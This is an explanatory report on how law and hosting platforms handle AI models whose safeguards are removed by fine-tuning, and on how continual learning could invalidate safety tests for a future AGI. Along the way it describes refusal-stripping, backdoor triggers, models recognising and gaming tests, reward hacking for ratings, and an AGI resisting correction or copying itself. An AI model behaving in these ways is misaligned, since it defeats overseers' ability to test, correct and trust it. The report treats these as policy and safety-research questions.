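The European Commission reasons that a change on this scale will probably produce a significantly different model, whose risks the original provider could not have foreseen. It made the threshold relative because the same fine-tuning data takes more computing power on a larger model, so a fixed figure would treat large and small models unequally. It expects few modifiers to cross the threshold today and may revise its approach as the technology develops. The Commission adds in its answers to common questions that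 the high threshold lets most developers build on existing models without an excessive burden.

The Commission will base its enforcement of the Act on the guidelines, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act.

### Why computing power is a poor measure of lost safeguards

The amount of computing used in fine-tuning is a poor guide to what happens to a model's safety training. Ten examples undid most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. If each had 300 tokens, training the 8-billion-weight model on them once would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations, less than a billionth of the threshold. Editing the weights directly requires no ordinary training.

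The Commission could still treat such a modifier as a provider, since the threshold is only indicative and the test is whether the model has changed significantly. But removing a model's refusals leaves it about as general and capable as before, so the Commission would have to base its case on systemic risk. The Act presumes that risk only for models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, nearly 14 times as many as the model in the example took.

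Lowering the threshold would also have a limited effect on safety, because only providers of models with systemic risk have to assess and reduce the dangers. Providers of other general-purpose models mainly have to document the model, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. A modifier who becomes a provider has these duties only for the modification. If the Commission classed a hobbyist who removed a small model's refusals as its provider, the hobbyist might have to publish a summary of the training data but would not have to restore the refusals.

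A threshold based on lost safeguards would cover many ordinary businesses that had weakened a model's refusals without knowing it, and regulators would need an agreed test for that loss. A narrower rule could cover only people who deliberately remove safeguards and then distribute the result. It would exempt businesses that weakened refusals unknowingly and would not depend on computing power, but it would also restrict researchers who share such models for good reasons.

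In the meantime, it is unclear who answers for changes below the threshold. Orrick infers from the guidelines that the original provider probably remains responsible for documenting the modified model, unless the modifier releases it under its own name or trademark. But modifiers have no duty to tell the original provider what they changed. Orrick points out that a fine-tuned model may have different biases and risks, and that if nobody updates the documentation, the transparency the Act is meant to bring could be lost.

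Orrick suggests that a company selling access to a closed model use its contracts to require customers to report their modifications, allow audits and cover any resulting fines. A customer who uses a fine-tuning service may not count as the modifier. The Commission decides this case by case, and one important factor is who controls the weights.

### When a new purpose matters more than new weights

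A company can also take on a provider's duties without changing a model's weights. In *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, the legal newsletter datalawgy lists three ways someone else can become responsible for a high-risk system under Article 25 of the AI Act. They can put their own name on it, modify it substantially, or change the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

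CERRE illustrates the last of these with a company that builds a recruitment tool on a general chatbot. The tool sends the chatbot a job description and a batch of CVs with fixed instructions, and returns a ranked list of candidates. The model is unchanged from the developer's release, but ranking candidates is a high-risk purpose, so the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must carry out a conformity assessment.

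Other cases are less clear. Staff in a personnel department might rank candidates themselves but ask a general assistant to summarise the CVs, and a poor summary could still keep someone from getting the job. A university teacher might use the assistant to write model answers and then mark the exams by hand. CERRE warns that a strict reading would turn many ordinary users into providers. It also considers an agent that starts doing high-risk work when nobody decided to use it for that purpose. Article 25 is written for cases where a person changes the purpose, so it fits this case badly.

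The original developer must also give the new provider the information and technical access needed to comply, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The European Parliament and Council added breaches of this duty to the offences that can lead to a fine. But a sentence in the terms of service may not be enough to keep a developer's own product out of the high-risk category. According to datalawgy, the Commission's draft guidelines take into account how the developer presents the product as a whole, including any examples that encourage high-risk uses.

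Article 25 therefore covers the recruitment tool, which the computing threshold misses. But it does not cover someone who removes a chatbot's refusals and offers the result as a general chatbot, because the high-risk list does not include that purpose.

### Bans on particular uses

The bans that start on 2 December 2026 are the EU's most direct rules on altered models, although they cover only sexual images, video and audio of people who have not consented, and child sexual abuse material. They apply to a provider if the system is intended to make such material, or if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it.

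Someone who retrains an image model for this purpose and puts it on the market clearly falls under the first case. The second could apply to the developer of the original model, depending on how well its safeguards should have withstood tampering. According to the recital that explains the ban, safeguards should protect against foreseeable ways to get around them "without significant technical modification". The recital does not define that phrase. Retraining a model used to clearly qualify as such a modification, but a court might view such changes differently now that a free program can strip a language model's refusals in minutes.

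Once a developer learns that people are getting around its safeguards, it must take reasonable corrective measures, which depend partly on how it released the system. The recital specifically mentions open-source releases, where the developer can do little more than improve the next version.

The Act also bars professional users from making the banned material with any system, even a lawful one whose safeguards they had to disable first. Private individuals are not "deployers" under the Act, so prosecuting them is left to national criminal law. Such laws can also cover the retraining itself, as Britain's does for models adapted to produce child abuse images. An offence of that kind applies regardless of how much computing the offender used.

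### Who compensates the victim?

Fines under the AI Act go to the authorities, so an injured person needs a different law to claim compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A manufacturer is liable if a defective product kills or injures someone, damages their property or destroys their private data, even if the manufacturer was not negligent.

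Under the directive, a court deciding whether a product was defective must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after release, so a manufacturer cannot simply blame what the software learned later. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it back on the market counts as the manufacturer of the modified version.

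Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. The exemption would probably cover a hobbyist who gives away an altered model. An injured person could still claim against a company that builds the same model into a product it sells.

### American laws on frontier models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier" models, which took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including later fine-tuning by the developer. Before releasing a frontier model, or a substantially modified version of one, the developer must publish a report on it. A major retraining can therefore require the original developer to publish a new report.

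SB 53 hardly affects other people who modify the model. It applies to those who have used, or intend to use, more than a threshold amount of computing power for training, so someone who fine-tunes a frontier model for a few dollars does not become a frontier developer. Training the 8-billion-weight model in the earlier example took less than a hundredth of that threshold.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and uses the same 10²⁶ figure. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered some models produced by distillation, if the computing cost more than $5 million. That would have included serious commercial copies but not hobbyists' models. New York has since amended the act to bring it closer to California's law.

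WYSU (2026) reports that members of the U.S. House of Representatives saw a demonstration of altered models in late April 2026. Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, said it was frightening how readily available they were. Congress has apparently not passed a law specifically on removing a model's safeguards, but the Take It Down Act of 2025 covers one possible result. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It applies whichever model made the image, but only once someone publishes the image or threatens to.

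### What a licence can do

A licence gives people the developer's permission to use its model and can set conditions on retraining, though some developers set hardly any. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets people modify and redistribute the model for almost any purpose if they keep the copyright notice, so removing R1's refusals does not break the licence. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires people to follow Meta's acceptable use policy and to pass the licence on with any modified version.

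European law gives developers a reason to limit the conditions in their licences. Providers of free and open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from some documentation duties, but only if the licence lets everyone use, modify and share the model. Orrick reports that the Commission will accept specific safety terms that reasonably restrict uses with a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. Since the guidelines do not list acceptable terms, a developer that forbids people to remove safeguards can't be certain of keeping the exemption.

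Enforcement is a bigger weakness. Normally only the developer, not a victim of the altered model, can sue over a broken licence. The developer has to find out who broke it, take them to a court with power over them, and decide that the case is worth the cost. Licences work best against established companies, which have lawyers and a reputation to protect, but these companies are also the least likely to distribute a dangerous model.

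### Hugging Face's rules and how it enforces them

Most altered models circulate through a few websites, and those sites can take a model down, which a licence cannot do. In 2022, when someone uploaded a language model trained on posts from the message board 4chan, Hugging Face had no content policy that covered the case, and its chief executive had to step in personally. The company now has such a policy, and according to a summary in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, users must take steps to reduce the risk of harmful misuse before they upload anything, and the company can remove content and suspend accounts.

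The policy also forbids models designed to disrupt computer systems, break into them or write malicious code (Stokel-Walker, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Transformer, 2026). Because this rule depends on what a model was designed to do, the maker of a model without refusals can say that it was designed only to answer questions, even though it will help with an attack if someone asks. The developer of one program for removing refusals told Stokel-Walker that the program turns a model into "an answering machine", and nothing more.

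Hugging Face does not seem to apply the rule consistently. In early October 2026, it removed an altered version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, whose name advertised it for cyberattacks. In November, Stokel-Walker found that the same user still had other unrestricted models on the site, including another version of GLM-5.3. Other users were advertising models for attacks, and one model's makers claimed to have tested it by producing working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer his questions about why it had removed one model and not the others.

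The choice of GLM-5.3 matters because the model is capable. Stokel-Walker cites tests by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, it complied with every harmful request after the researchers removed its safeguards. Given Anthropic's commercial interest, an independent test would be welcome.

Earlier cases involving sexual images followed a similar pattern. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that when journalists sent Hugging Face the addresses of models for making deepfake pornography, the company removed some but not all of them and did not ban the most active uploaders. In July 2026, a European watchdog tested nine leading image tools on the site, and seven would undress a woman when plainly asked. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*,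 adds that only 3% of the tools had any moderation. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, notes in *Hugging Face* that the company says it removes models that break its rules, but that users have reportedly uploaded harmful ones anyway.

Altered models have legitimate uses, which is a reason to leave many of them online, but this doesn't explain why a site should remove one model advertised for attacks and keep another. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering such models to everyone is different. Removing them from a large public site would therefore mainly affect people without the skill or patience to look elsewhere, which may still be worthwhile.

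Hosts face little legal pressure. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer uploads its model to someone else's repository, the developer, not the host, is the provider. The EU's Digital Services Act generally protects hosts from liability for users' illegal files until the hosts know about the files, and then they have to act quickly. But an altered text model is not necessarily illegal, so telling the host about it may not create any duty to remove it.

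### If the modifier is anonymous or abroad

Suppose someone known only by a username removes the refusals from an open-weight model and shares the result online for free. A French company uses it for customer service, and a criminal in another country uses it to write fraudulent messages.

The European Commission applies the AI Act to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are, and providers outside the EU normally have to appoint a representative inside it. But this uploader is probably not a provider, because they used far too little computing power. Placing a model on the market also means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, and a hobby may not qualify. Even if the uploader did break the law, the authorities would have to identify them, perhaps from the host's records, and then get help from the country where the uploader lives.

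The original developer is easy to find but did not make the change. If its model carries systemic risk, the developer must assess and reduce the dangers of releasing it. Altered versions appear within days, so the developer can hardly claim that tampering was unforeseeable. For a smaller model, its duties are mostly documentation. What the criminal did counts as fraud in almost any country, whether or not AI was involved, but the criminal may be as hard to find as the uploader.

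The French company is the easiest to hold to account because it has an address, assets and customers who can complain. If it used the model to rank job applicants, it would take on a provider's duties from December 2027. If it sold a product containing the model, it could be liable for injuries. It could not excuse itself by blaming an unknown uploader.

The law can also reach the host and the companies that process its payments. Civitai, another site for sharing models, banned models that imitate real people after pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face.

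## Would an AGI have to keep learning after release, and could it still be tested?

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) would almost certainly have to gain knowledge and skills after release, because no developer can foresee everything users will want. Researchers disagree about whether this would require changing its weights. If its weights did change, the results of safety tests done before release would gradually stop applying to the model in use, and all the proposed remedies depend on methods that don't exist yet.

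### What would count as an AGI?

Most definitions compare an AGI with people, but they differ on which people and which tasks. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Dario Amodei of Anthropic talks about a "country of geniuses in a data center". Anthropic describes this as a system that matches Nobel Prize winners intellectually and can use any software that people use for digital work. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that it was very clear no such system existed yet.

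Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, thinks the term "AGI" has misled people. He told Patel that it caught on as a reaction to "narrow" AI, such as programs that could only play chess, so people came to imagine a finished system that could do everything. By that standard, he says, "a human being is not an AGI", because everyone lacks a huge amount of knowledge and makes up for it by learning. He would rather picture a system like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but is eager to go out and become a programmer or a doctor.

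Sutskever sees learning after release as part of what an AGI is. A system with fixed weights could still qualify under the charter's definition on the day of its release, if it already did most jobs well enough. Most of the disagreement is about whether anyone could build such a system, and we can't determine that from the definition.

### The case for learning on the job

Patel (2025) bases his argument on more than 100 hours of trying to get language models to help with his podcast. He rated their work tidying transcripts and picking out clips at 5 out of 10, but he was more bothered that they didn't get better. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things about what he and his audience liked, and he could find no way to teach a model in the same way.

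He compares the situation to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. When a student makes a first mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes down what went wrong for the next student. Nobody learns to play from these notes, however good they become.

Patel concedes that models do learn within a session. When he rewrote a bad paragraph and showed the model his version, its next suggestions improved, but it lost that understanding when the session ended. Summaries preserve only some of it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, sometimes undid an improvement that he and the agent had worked out together, because the reason for it was missing from the summary.

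A later essay, *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, notes that developers pay other companies to build environments in which models practice using a web browser or a spreadsheet. It argues that this practice is pointless if models will soon learn such things on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't.

The dilemma leaves out a third possibility, that developers might train models on so many skills in advance that the models have little left to learn at work. This approach would be clumsy, but it could still produce a capable worker.

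In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) give a more general reason to doubt that training in advance is enough. A model can fail unpredictably when its input differs from its training data. They argue that a larger training set doesn't fix this, because real life always contains rare cases that nobody collected and the world keeps changing. At present, human experts handle this by gathering new data and rebuilding the model, so the learning takes place outside the system.

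The proposed system has one component that learns by observing, another that learns by acting, and a third that controls what the system pays attention to and when it switches between the two. A toddler does something similar when she stops pressing buttons on a new toy at random and watches another child instead.

The reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton and his colleague Khurram Javed reach a similar conclusion from their "big world hypothesis". Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* summarises the hypothesis as the claim that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's approximations always need updating.

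These arguments make a good case that a fixed model will become outdated, but they don't establish that its weights have to change while people are using it. A developer could instead update the text the model reads, or replace the model before it becomes outdated enough to bother users.

### The case for fixed weights

Amodei thinks two methods developers already have may be enough. One is training on a vast range of material, which gives a model much broader knowledge than any person has. The other is in-context learning, which he compares to a slightly weaker, shorter version of learning on the job. He told Patel that a context of a million tokens can hold days of human learning.

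That is far less than Patel's video editor would take in over six months. A million tokens is about 750,000 English words, which takes around 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours, or roughly 20 million tokens at reading speed. Much of what an editor learns comes from watching and listening, which may take more tokens than reading.

Amodei regards longer contexts as an engineering problem. An operator has to store temporary numbers for everything in the context, and these take up a lot of scarce chip memory. Models also perform worse on texts much longer than those they were trained on, so developers have to train them on long texts too.

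Amodei also points to programming, where few customers complain that Claude hasn't spent a year at their company. Patel replies that programming is unusual because the existing code works as a written memory of the project. Amodei thinks this supports his view, since the model gets from its context what a new employee might need six months to learn. Both points seem fair. Text can replace experience that people have written down, but much of what makes an editor good has never been written down.

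Text was a poor substitute for training in some of the experiments described earlier, but those mostly used a small model. *When Memories Get Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that newer models are better at ignoring irrelevant notes, and predicts that memory alone will provide quite useful "continual learning" over 2026 and 2027. This is one user's impression, not the result of a systematic test.

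Another alternative is for the developer to release new versions often. It could collect a week's experience from every workplace, train a new version on it, and test that version before releasing it. One of the writers of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, describes this as the likely route in a reply to Patel's essay, with fine-tuning runs weekly at first and later daily, using more and more data from real work. Cursor already does something like this every few hours for programming. The approach works less well for learning one customer's private habits, unless the developer trains and tests a separate version for that customer.

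The engineer and futurist Eric Drexler proposed a more thorough separation in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argues that the word "intelligence" mixes up the capacity to learn, which a child has a lot of, with competence at a task, which an expert has a lot of, and that engineers can put the two in different systems. Some systems would do research and develop new AI services. The services would carry out limited tasks and send information from their work back to the developers. Together they could do anything an AGI could do, including learning a new job, but no single system would both learn continually and act in the world.

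Drexler's arrangement lets developers test a system after it learns and before it is used, which is its main attraction for safety. Its weakness is that customers with an unfamiliar problem have to wait for a new version, and in the meantime they may switch to a company whose system learns during use.

Some of the most important work may also not require learning as efficiently as a person does. In another reply to Patel, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that reinforcement learning already resembles how people learn on the job, by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but he considers these differences of degree, which developers can partly make up for with more computing and practice.

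Greenblatt's figures imply that AI models still learn far less efficiently than people. He estimates that a human brain does perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and he expected training runs of 10²⁷ operations soon, which is over 3,000 lifetimes' worth. If a model learned as much per operation as a talented person does, such a run should produce something vastly superhuman. He expects AI systems to take over AI research before they match the best people at learning from little experience.

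### When will it happen?

In June 2025, Patel gave a 50% chance that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. The *AI 2027* writer gave the end of 2028 for the same milestone, because he expects AI systems with superhuman programming skills to speed up the research. In February 2026, Amodei saw a good chance that Anthropic or someone else would solve continual learning within a year or two. Dupoux and colleagues think that fully autonomous learning across many fields is probably decades away.

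The forecasts differ partly because they are about different achievements. It is much easier for a model to become a good video editor for one client than for a machine to learn about the physical world as a child does.

Transformer reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. By late November of that year, no leading developer was known to have announced a model that learns from use by updating its weights, so the prediction looked likely to fail if read strictly.

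In some of the year's research, AI models edited model weights. The Rio Times reported eight sessions in which the model that edited its own weights submitted three edits and withdrew five. Each session started from the original weights, so gains did not carry over to the next. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or made edits that broke them. In separate work from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a set of maths problems from 7.9% to 48.1%. In that work one model was editing another, and neither was learning from its users.

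On a looser reading, "solved" is hard to define. Lampinen (2026), in *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, writes that the field spent years on what now look like the wrong problems. Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues (2026), in *To Retain or to Adapt?*, question the assumption that a system should retain everything it has learned. A tax adviser, for example, needs this year's rules more than those of 1998. If a good learner may forget some things, tests that penalise all forgetting measure the wrong goal.

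In December 2025, Patel predicted that developers would probably release something in 2026 that they called continual learning. He expected it to be progress, but thought that reaching human level might take another five to ten years. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, told Transformer that a true continual learner would have to gather its own training data and work out what problem it was trying to solve. Nobody has yet demonstrated a system that does this.

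### How a test result expires

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot to show what would happen to safety tests if a system kept learning after release. Before release, evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known security flaws and writes secure code by default. After release, its weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Six months later, the test report may be wrong in three ways.

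First, CodeBot may have become better at hacking. Security researchers discuss flaws with it for good reasons, and it learns from them how to exploit those flaws. Nobody intended this, and the original test of its hacking ability no longer applies.

Experiments support part of this story. Training can add dangerous ability, as OpenAI found when it deliberately retrained gpt-oss on biology. Cursor reports small improvements from ordinary use. But no published experiment has shown a model becoming dangerous through everyday conversations. Learning can also make a model less capable. In the experiment with invented facts, 20 updates considerably lowered a small model's scores on unrelated questions.

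For an AGI, the growth could be much faster. Patel says that copies of a model can pool what they learn, which people can't do. If thousands of copies worked in different jobs, one model could learn all of those jobs, and he thinks it might in effect become superintelligent without any new invention. The millionth copy in the same job would probably learn little that the others had missed, so the growth might level off. Even so, the public would soon be using a model much closer to an expert in everything than the novice that evaluators had tested.

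CodeBot may also gradually become less willing to refuse. Some users object to a refusal by saying, often truthfully, that they are security professionals. Suppose that of 100 people who object, 95 are honest and five are criminals. All 100 will be satisfied if CodeBot gives in, and none will be if it refuses again. The criminals' victims don't rate the answer, so updates that reward user satisfaction will teach CodeBot to give in.

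The evidence for this second change is the strongest of the three. Fine-tuning on harmless instructions weakened refusals in several models, user feedback helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, and agents became more reckless after a user told them to stop asking for confirmation. The last effect came from stored text, with no change to the model's weights. It is still conjecture that users could gradually shift a deployed model's weights by objecting to its refusals. Cursor's experience suggests that a developer who watches closely can catch some changes of this kind early.

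The third possibility is that CodeBot learns to recognise tests. Evaluators tend to write more formally than customers and to try systematic variations on a question. If CodeBot behaves more cautiously whenever it sees that style, the results will look reassuring, but evaluators will learn little about how it behaves with everyone else.

Models with fixed weights can already tell some tests from real use, and Qi's team trained one to misbehave only when it saw a secret phrase. Nobody has yet shown that a model would start behaving differently in tests just by learning from its users, so this is the most speculative part of the example.

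Methods for making a model safe have a similar problem. The AI researcher Stephanie Chan points out in her talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) that many of them, including the usual training on human or AI feedback, assume a single base model that stays the same. If the model keeps learning from other signals afterwards, nothing guarantees that the effects of these methods will last.

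### Could its goals change as well?

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, argues that a system's goals may change if it keeps learning. In his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), he describes a design with three main parts. The first learns a model of the world, the second learns to judge how good or bad a thought or plan is, and the third, which is mostly fixed, supplies the rewards that the second learns from.

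In a system like this, a goal is an idea in the world model that the system has learned to judge as good. Further learning can change which ideas the system judges as good, or change the idea itself. Suppose an AGI has learned to value helping customers. If customers it has helped usually leave high ratings, later rewards may lead it to value the ratings themselves, and then anything else that produces them. Or it might still value helping customers but discover that most of its "customers" are now other AI programs, and have to work out what helping them means. Its developer never tested it on that question because it didn't arise before release.

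Dupoux and colleagues raise a related concern by comparing artificial agents with animals. Evolution selected animals for reproduction, but day to day they pursue substitutes such as play and exploration, which can go wrong, as in addiction or self-harm. An artificial agent that learned from similar internal signals might go wrong in similar ways. The researchers also expect that giving a system more freedom to explore will make it harder to guarantee that it stays aligned with its intended objectives.

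Some results from current models fit this argument. Training on bad car advice made GPT-4o recommend robbing a bank, so narrow training can broadly change what a model seems to be trying to do. Cursor's Composer learned to ask unnecessary questions because asking them protected its score. In both cases, though, a company or research team set up the training, and it is debatable whether a language model has goals in Byrnes's sense. The idea that an AGI would change its goals through its own experience is still conjecture.

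An AGI's goals may also stay somewhat stable as it learns. A system that understands its own learning would have a motive to avoid changes to its goals, since a changed version would no longer pursue them. That may be reassuring if the goals are good, but the same motive would lead the system to resist correction if they are slightly wrong.

### Learning as a way to correct mistakes

Continued learning could also make an AGI safer, because people could correct it. No developer will get everything right before release, and a model with fixed weights repeats each mistake in every copy until somebody replaces it. CodeBot's frozen version would make the same error on a customer's code even after a hundred corrections, so a system that learned from the first complaint would do less harm.

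Patel made a version of this case to Sutskever. Aeroplanes crash much less often per mile than they did decades ago, and bugs in the operating system Linux are much harder to find. He attributed this mostly to real-world use, in which people noticed failures and fixed them, and saw no reason why AGI should be different. Sutskever had come to think that developers should release powerful AI gradually, because people find it very hard to imagine systems they haven't seen.

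The argument is right that experience finds problems that tests miss. When part of an airliner fails, engineers study the failure, change the design and test the new part before passengers depend on it. Linux developers likewise review a correction before they release it. Both examples support frequent updates with a check before each one, and give much less support to a system that changes itself while people are using it.

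A mistake also gets corrected only if somebody notices it and wants it fixed, which the users who enjoyed GPT-4o's flattery did not. An AGI that quietly helped its users at other people's expense would get approval from those users, whose feedback it learned from. If all its copies shared what they learned, mistakes would spread among them as fast as improvements.

The ability to retrain an AGI therefore seems valuable, perhaps essential. But correcting it doesn't require letting every interaction retrain it automatically.

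### What would keep the tests valid?

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists several possible remedies and says that none is fully developed. One is a limit on drift, under which the model may keep learning but needs a new evaluation if it moves more than a set distance from the version that evaluators tested.

The limit has to apply to the total change. Suppose a rule let each daily update lower the refusal rate by up to 0.1 percentage points. A model that started at 99% could be down to 79% after 200 days without breaking the rule.

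Deciding what to measure is a bigger difficulty. Distance between weights is easy to calculate but a poor guide to behaviour, as in the experiment where changes too small to survive rounding lowered a test score by 8 points. Limits on test results are more meaningful, and the legal plans for medical devices use them, but these limits cover only what somebody thought to test. No measure of change in the weights reliably predicts change in behaviour.

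Theory could eventually supply one. *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks* (Shan, Li and Sompolinsky, 2026) gives a mathematical account of continual learning in deep, wide networks, and notes how little theory there has been of when and why it fails. The account is about forgetting, and would still have to be extended to safe behaviour, which is loosely defined.

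Update logs would record what the model learned and when, so that investigators could find out how its behaviour had changed. Storing the data is feasible, though it would include a lot of private conversation. But there is no reliable way to trace a bad habit to the updates that caused it when millions of small changes have affected the same weights, or to remove a single lesson afterwards. An operator who discovered on day 100 that something had gone wrong on day 40 could go back to the day 39 checkpoint and retrain on the later data without the harmful part. That would work only if the operator could recognise the harmful part, and it would be expensive to do often.

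Developers might instead separate the parts of a model that must stay stable from the parts that learn. Google's Titans design already keeps its core fixed while a small memory module changes. Dupoux and colleagues propose a design whose controller stays fixed during the agent's life, and they suggest that people should be able to audit the controller and intervene in it.

But keeping part of a system fixed doesn't guarantee that its behaviour stays fixed. An adapter can remove a model's refusals without changing any of the original weights. The separation would protect anything only if the stable part had final control over what the system does and could interpret situations that the changing part had only just learned about. Nobody has built a general model like that. Liu also warns that when several learning systems run side by side, it is hard to tell which one caused an error.

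Continuous certification would replace the single test with permanent monitoring, so regulators could see how the model was behaving in real time. The Initiative warns that a model that learns from everything will also learn from being tested, and may get better at passing tests without getting safer. An operator could avoid most of this problem by copying the weights, switching off learning in the copy and testing that. The copy would be slightly out of date, but it couldn't pass anything from the test back to the original.

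The amount of testing is harder to reduce. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 1% of dangerous requests and an update raises that to 2%. With 100 test prompts, the difference is about one answer, which could easily be chance. To detect the change four times out of five with an ordinary statistical test, evaluators would need about 2,300 prompts for each version. A machine can run that many quickly for a single subject, but expert testing for biological weapons takes people and time. If every customer's copy learned separately, there might be a million versions to certify. Continuous certification therefore needs automatic tests as good as expert testing. It also needs regulators to have a legal right to examine a company's model at any moment.

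The last remedy is to look inside the model and check whether the mechanism that produces CodeBot's refusals is still there, instead of testing whether it still refuses. The Initiative imagines 50 internal features that implement refusal. Checking these would be much quicker than trying large numbers of prompts, so an operator could do it after every batch of updates and might see the mechanism weaken before the behaviour changed.

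OpenAI's work on the "toxic persona" pattern is an encouraging start, because the researchers found the pattern by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. But they already knew that the model had gone wrong, and they had time to study it. Most current methods describe a model at one moment. As the weights change, a feature may move, split or take on a different meaning, and researchers have no mature way to track these changes. They would also need to know that their list of features was complete. A model could keep all 50 refusal features but learn to process requests in a way that no longer activates them.

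Some of these remedies would work much better together. An operator could test the system when it drifted past a set limit, use the log to help explain any failure, and restore a saved checkpoint. This would already be practical for a system that updated once a week, because each version would stay unchanged long enough for somebody to examine it.

The Rio Times reports that the researchers who built the self-editing model want a similar safeguard, in which a person approves every model made by another model. That was manageable when eight sessions produced three edits. Amodei has gone further and raised the possibility of keeping AI safe by leaving out continual learning altogether, perhaps under an international treaty, though he doubts that countries would agree. A developer could give up continual learning and lose little if fixed weights and good notes are enough for an AGI, but if Patel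 is right that they are not, it would lose most of the product's value.

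## What would change if anyone could retrain an AGI?

Retraining an AGI would be more dangerous than retraining a chatbot, mainly because the altered system could carry out a harmful plan itself, in as many copies as its owner could afford to run. The AGI's good behaviour at release would offer limited protection, because retraining would change the weights that produced it. The danger would depend on how many people could retrain the system, how often they made it dangerous, and how well everyone else could withstand the result.

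### From advice to action

A developer could build an AGI that is honest, refuses harmful work and accepts correction, and then publish its weights. A criminal and a careless company could each download them.

If a criminal retrains one of today's models, it mostly gives advice, and the criminal still has to do the work and recover from mistakes. When OpenAI retrained gpt-oss for harm, the model failed at hacking largely because it managed its time badly and stopped too soon. An AGI would have few such weaknesses, since by definition it does most intellectual work about as well as capable people. Its owner could name a target, such as a hospital's network, and leave it to work for weeks. Physical steps would still require people, equipment and materials, but an AGI could order supplies and hire people who didn't know what they were helping with.

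The careless company wants a purchasing manager and fine-tunes the AGI on records that contain subtle mistakes. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad car advice led it to recommend robbing a bank, which did little harm because the reader could ignore the answer. An AGI that changed in a similar way might already have access to the company's accounts. Nobody knows whether an AGI would generalise from bad data as GPT-4o did, but finding out in use would put the company at greater risk.

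Copying would multiply either problem. The American research organisation RAND (2024) cites an estimate that running a leading model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At half a cent, a copy that wrote 50 tokens a second nonstop would cost about $22 a day, and a thousand copies about $22,000. An early AGI would probably cost much more to run and need more than a laptop. Even so, copies could spare a criminal from having to find, pay and trust a thousand skilled accomplices.

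An AGI could also continue its own training. Today, a retrained open-weight model normally stays as it is until a person trains it again. An AGI that could do a machine-learning engineer's job could write new training data and run the next round itself, which might correct a small flaw or make it worse. Its goals might also drift as it learned from ordinary use. A well-behaved AGI might refuse to help someone retrain it for harm, but a person who had the weights could retrain it without its agreement. The altered copy could then help that person retrain other copies.

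Nobody could recall copies of a released AGI, just as nobody can recall today's open-weight models. Casper and colleagues point out that such models often pass through many stages of modification in several countries, so it can be hard to tell who introduced a fault. With an AGI, even the person who made a dangerous change might lose control of the system if it copied its weights to other machines. Such self-copying is conjecture, but a chatbot that only answers questions could not do it.

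### Ten retrainers or a thousand

A simple calculation shows why the number of people with access matters. Suppose each of n actors has a 0.1% chance per year of retraining the AGI dangerously, and no actor's behaviour affects another's. One actor gets through the year safely with a probability of 0.999, and all n do so with a probability of 0.999 multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one dangerous case is therefore

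1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

| Actors | At least one case in a year | At least one case in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.99% |

The 0.1% figure is invented, and nobody has the data to measure the real rate. But the table shows how a risk that looks negligible for each actor can become close to certain for the group.

The assumption of independence leaves out shared causes, which make trouble rarer but much larger. If all 1,000 actors use the same fine-tuning program, and the only danger is a flaw that has a 0.1% chance of appearing in it each year, the chance of at least one case in a given year falls from 63% to 0.1%. But if the flaw appears, all 1,000 actors have a dangerous AGI at once, so the average is still one case per year. One case can also become many if someone uploads an altered model for others to download.

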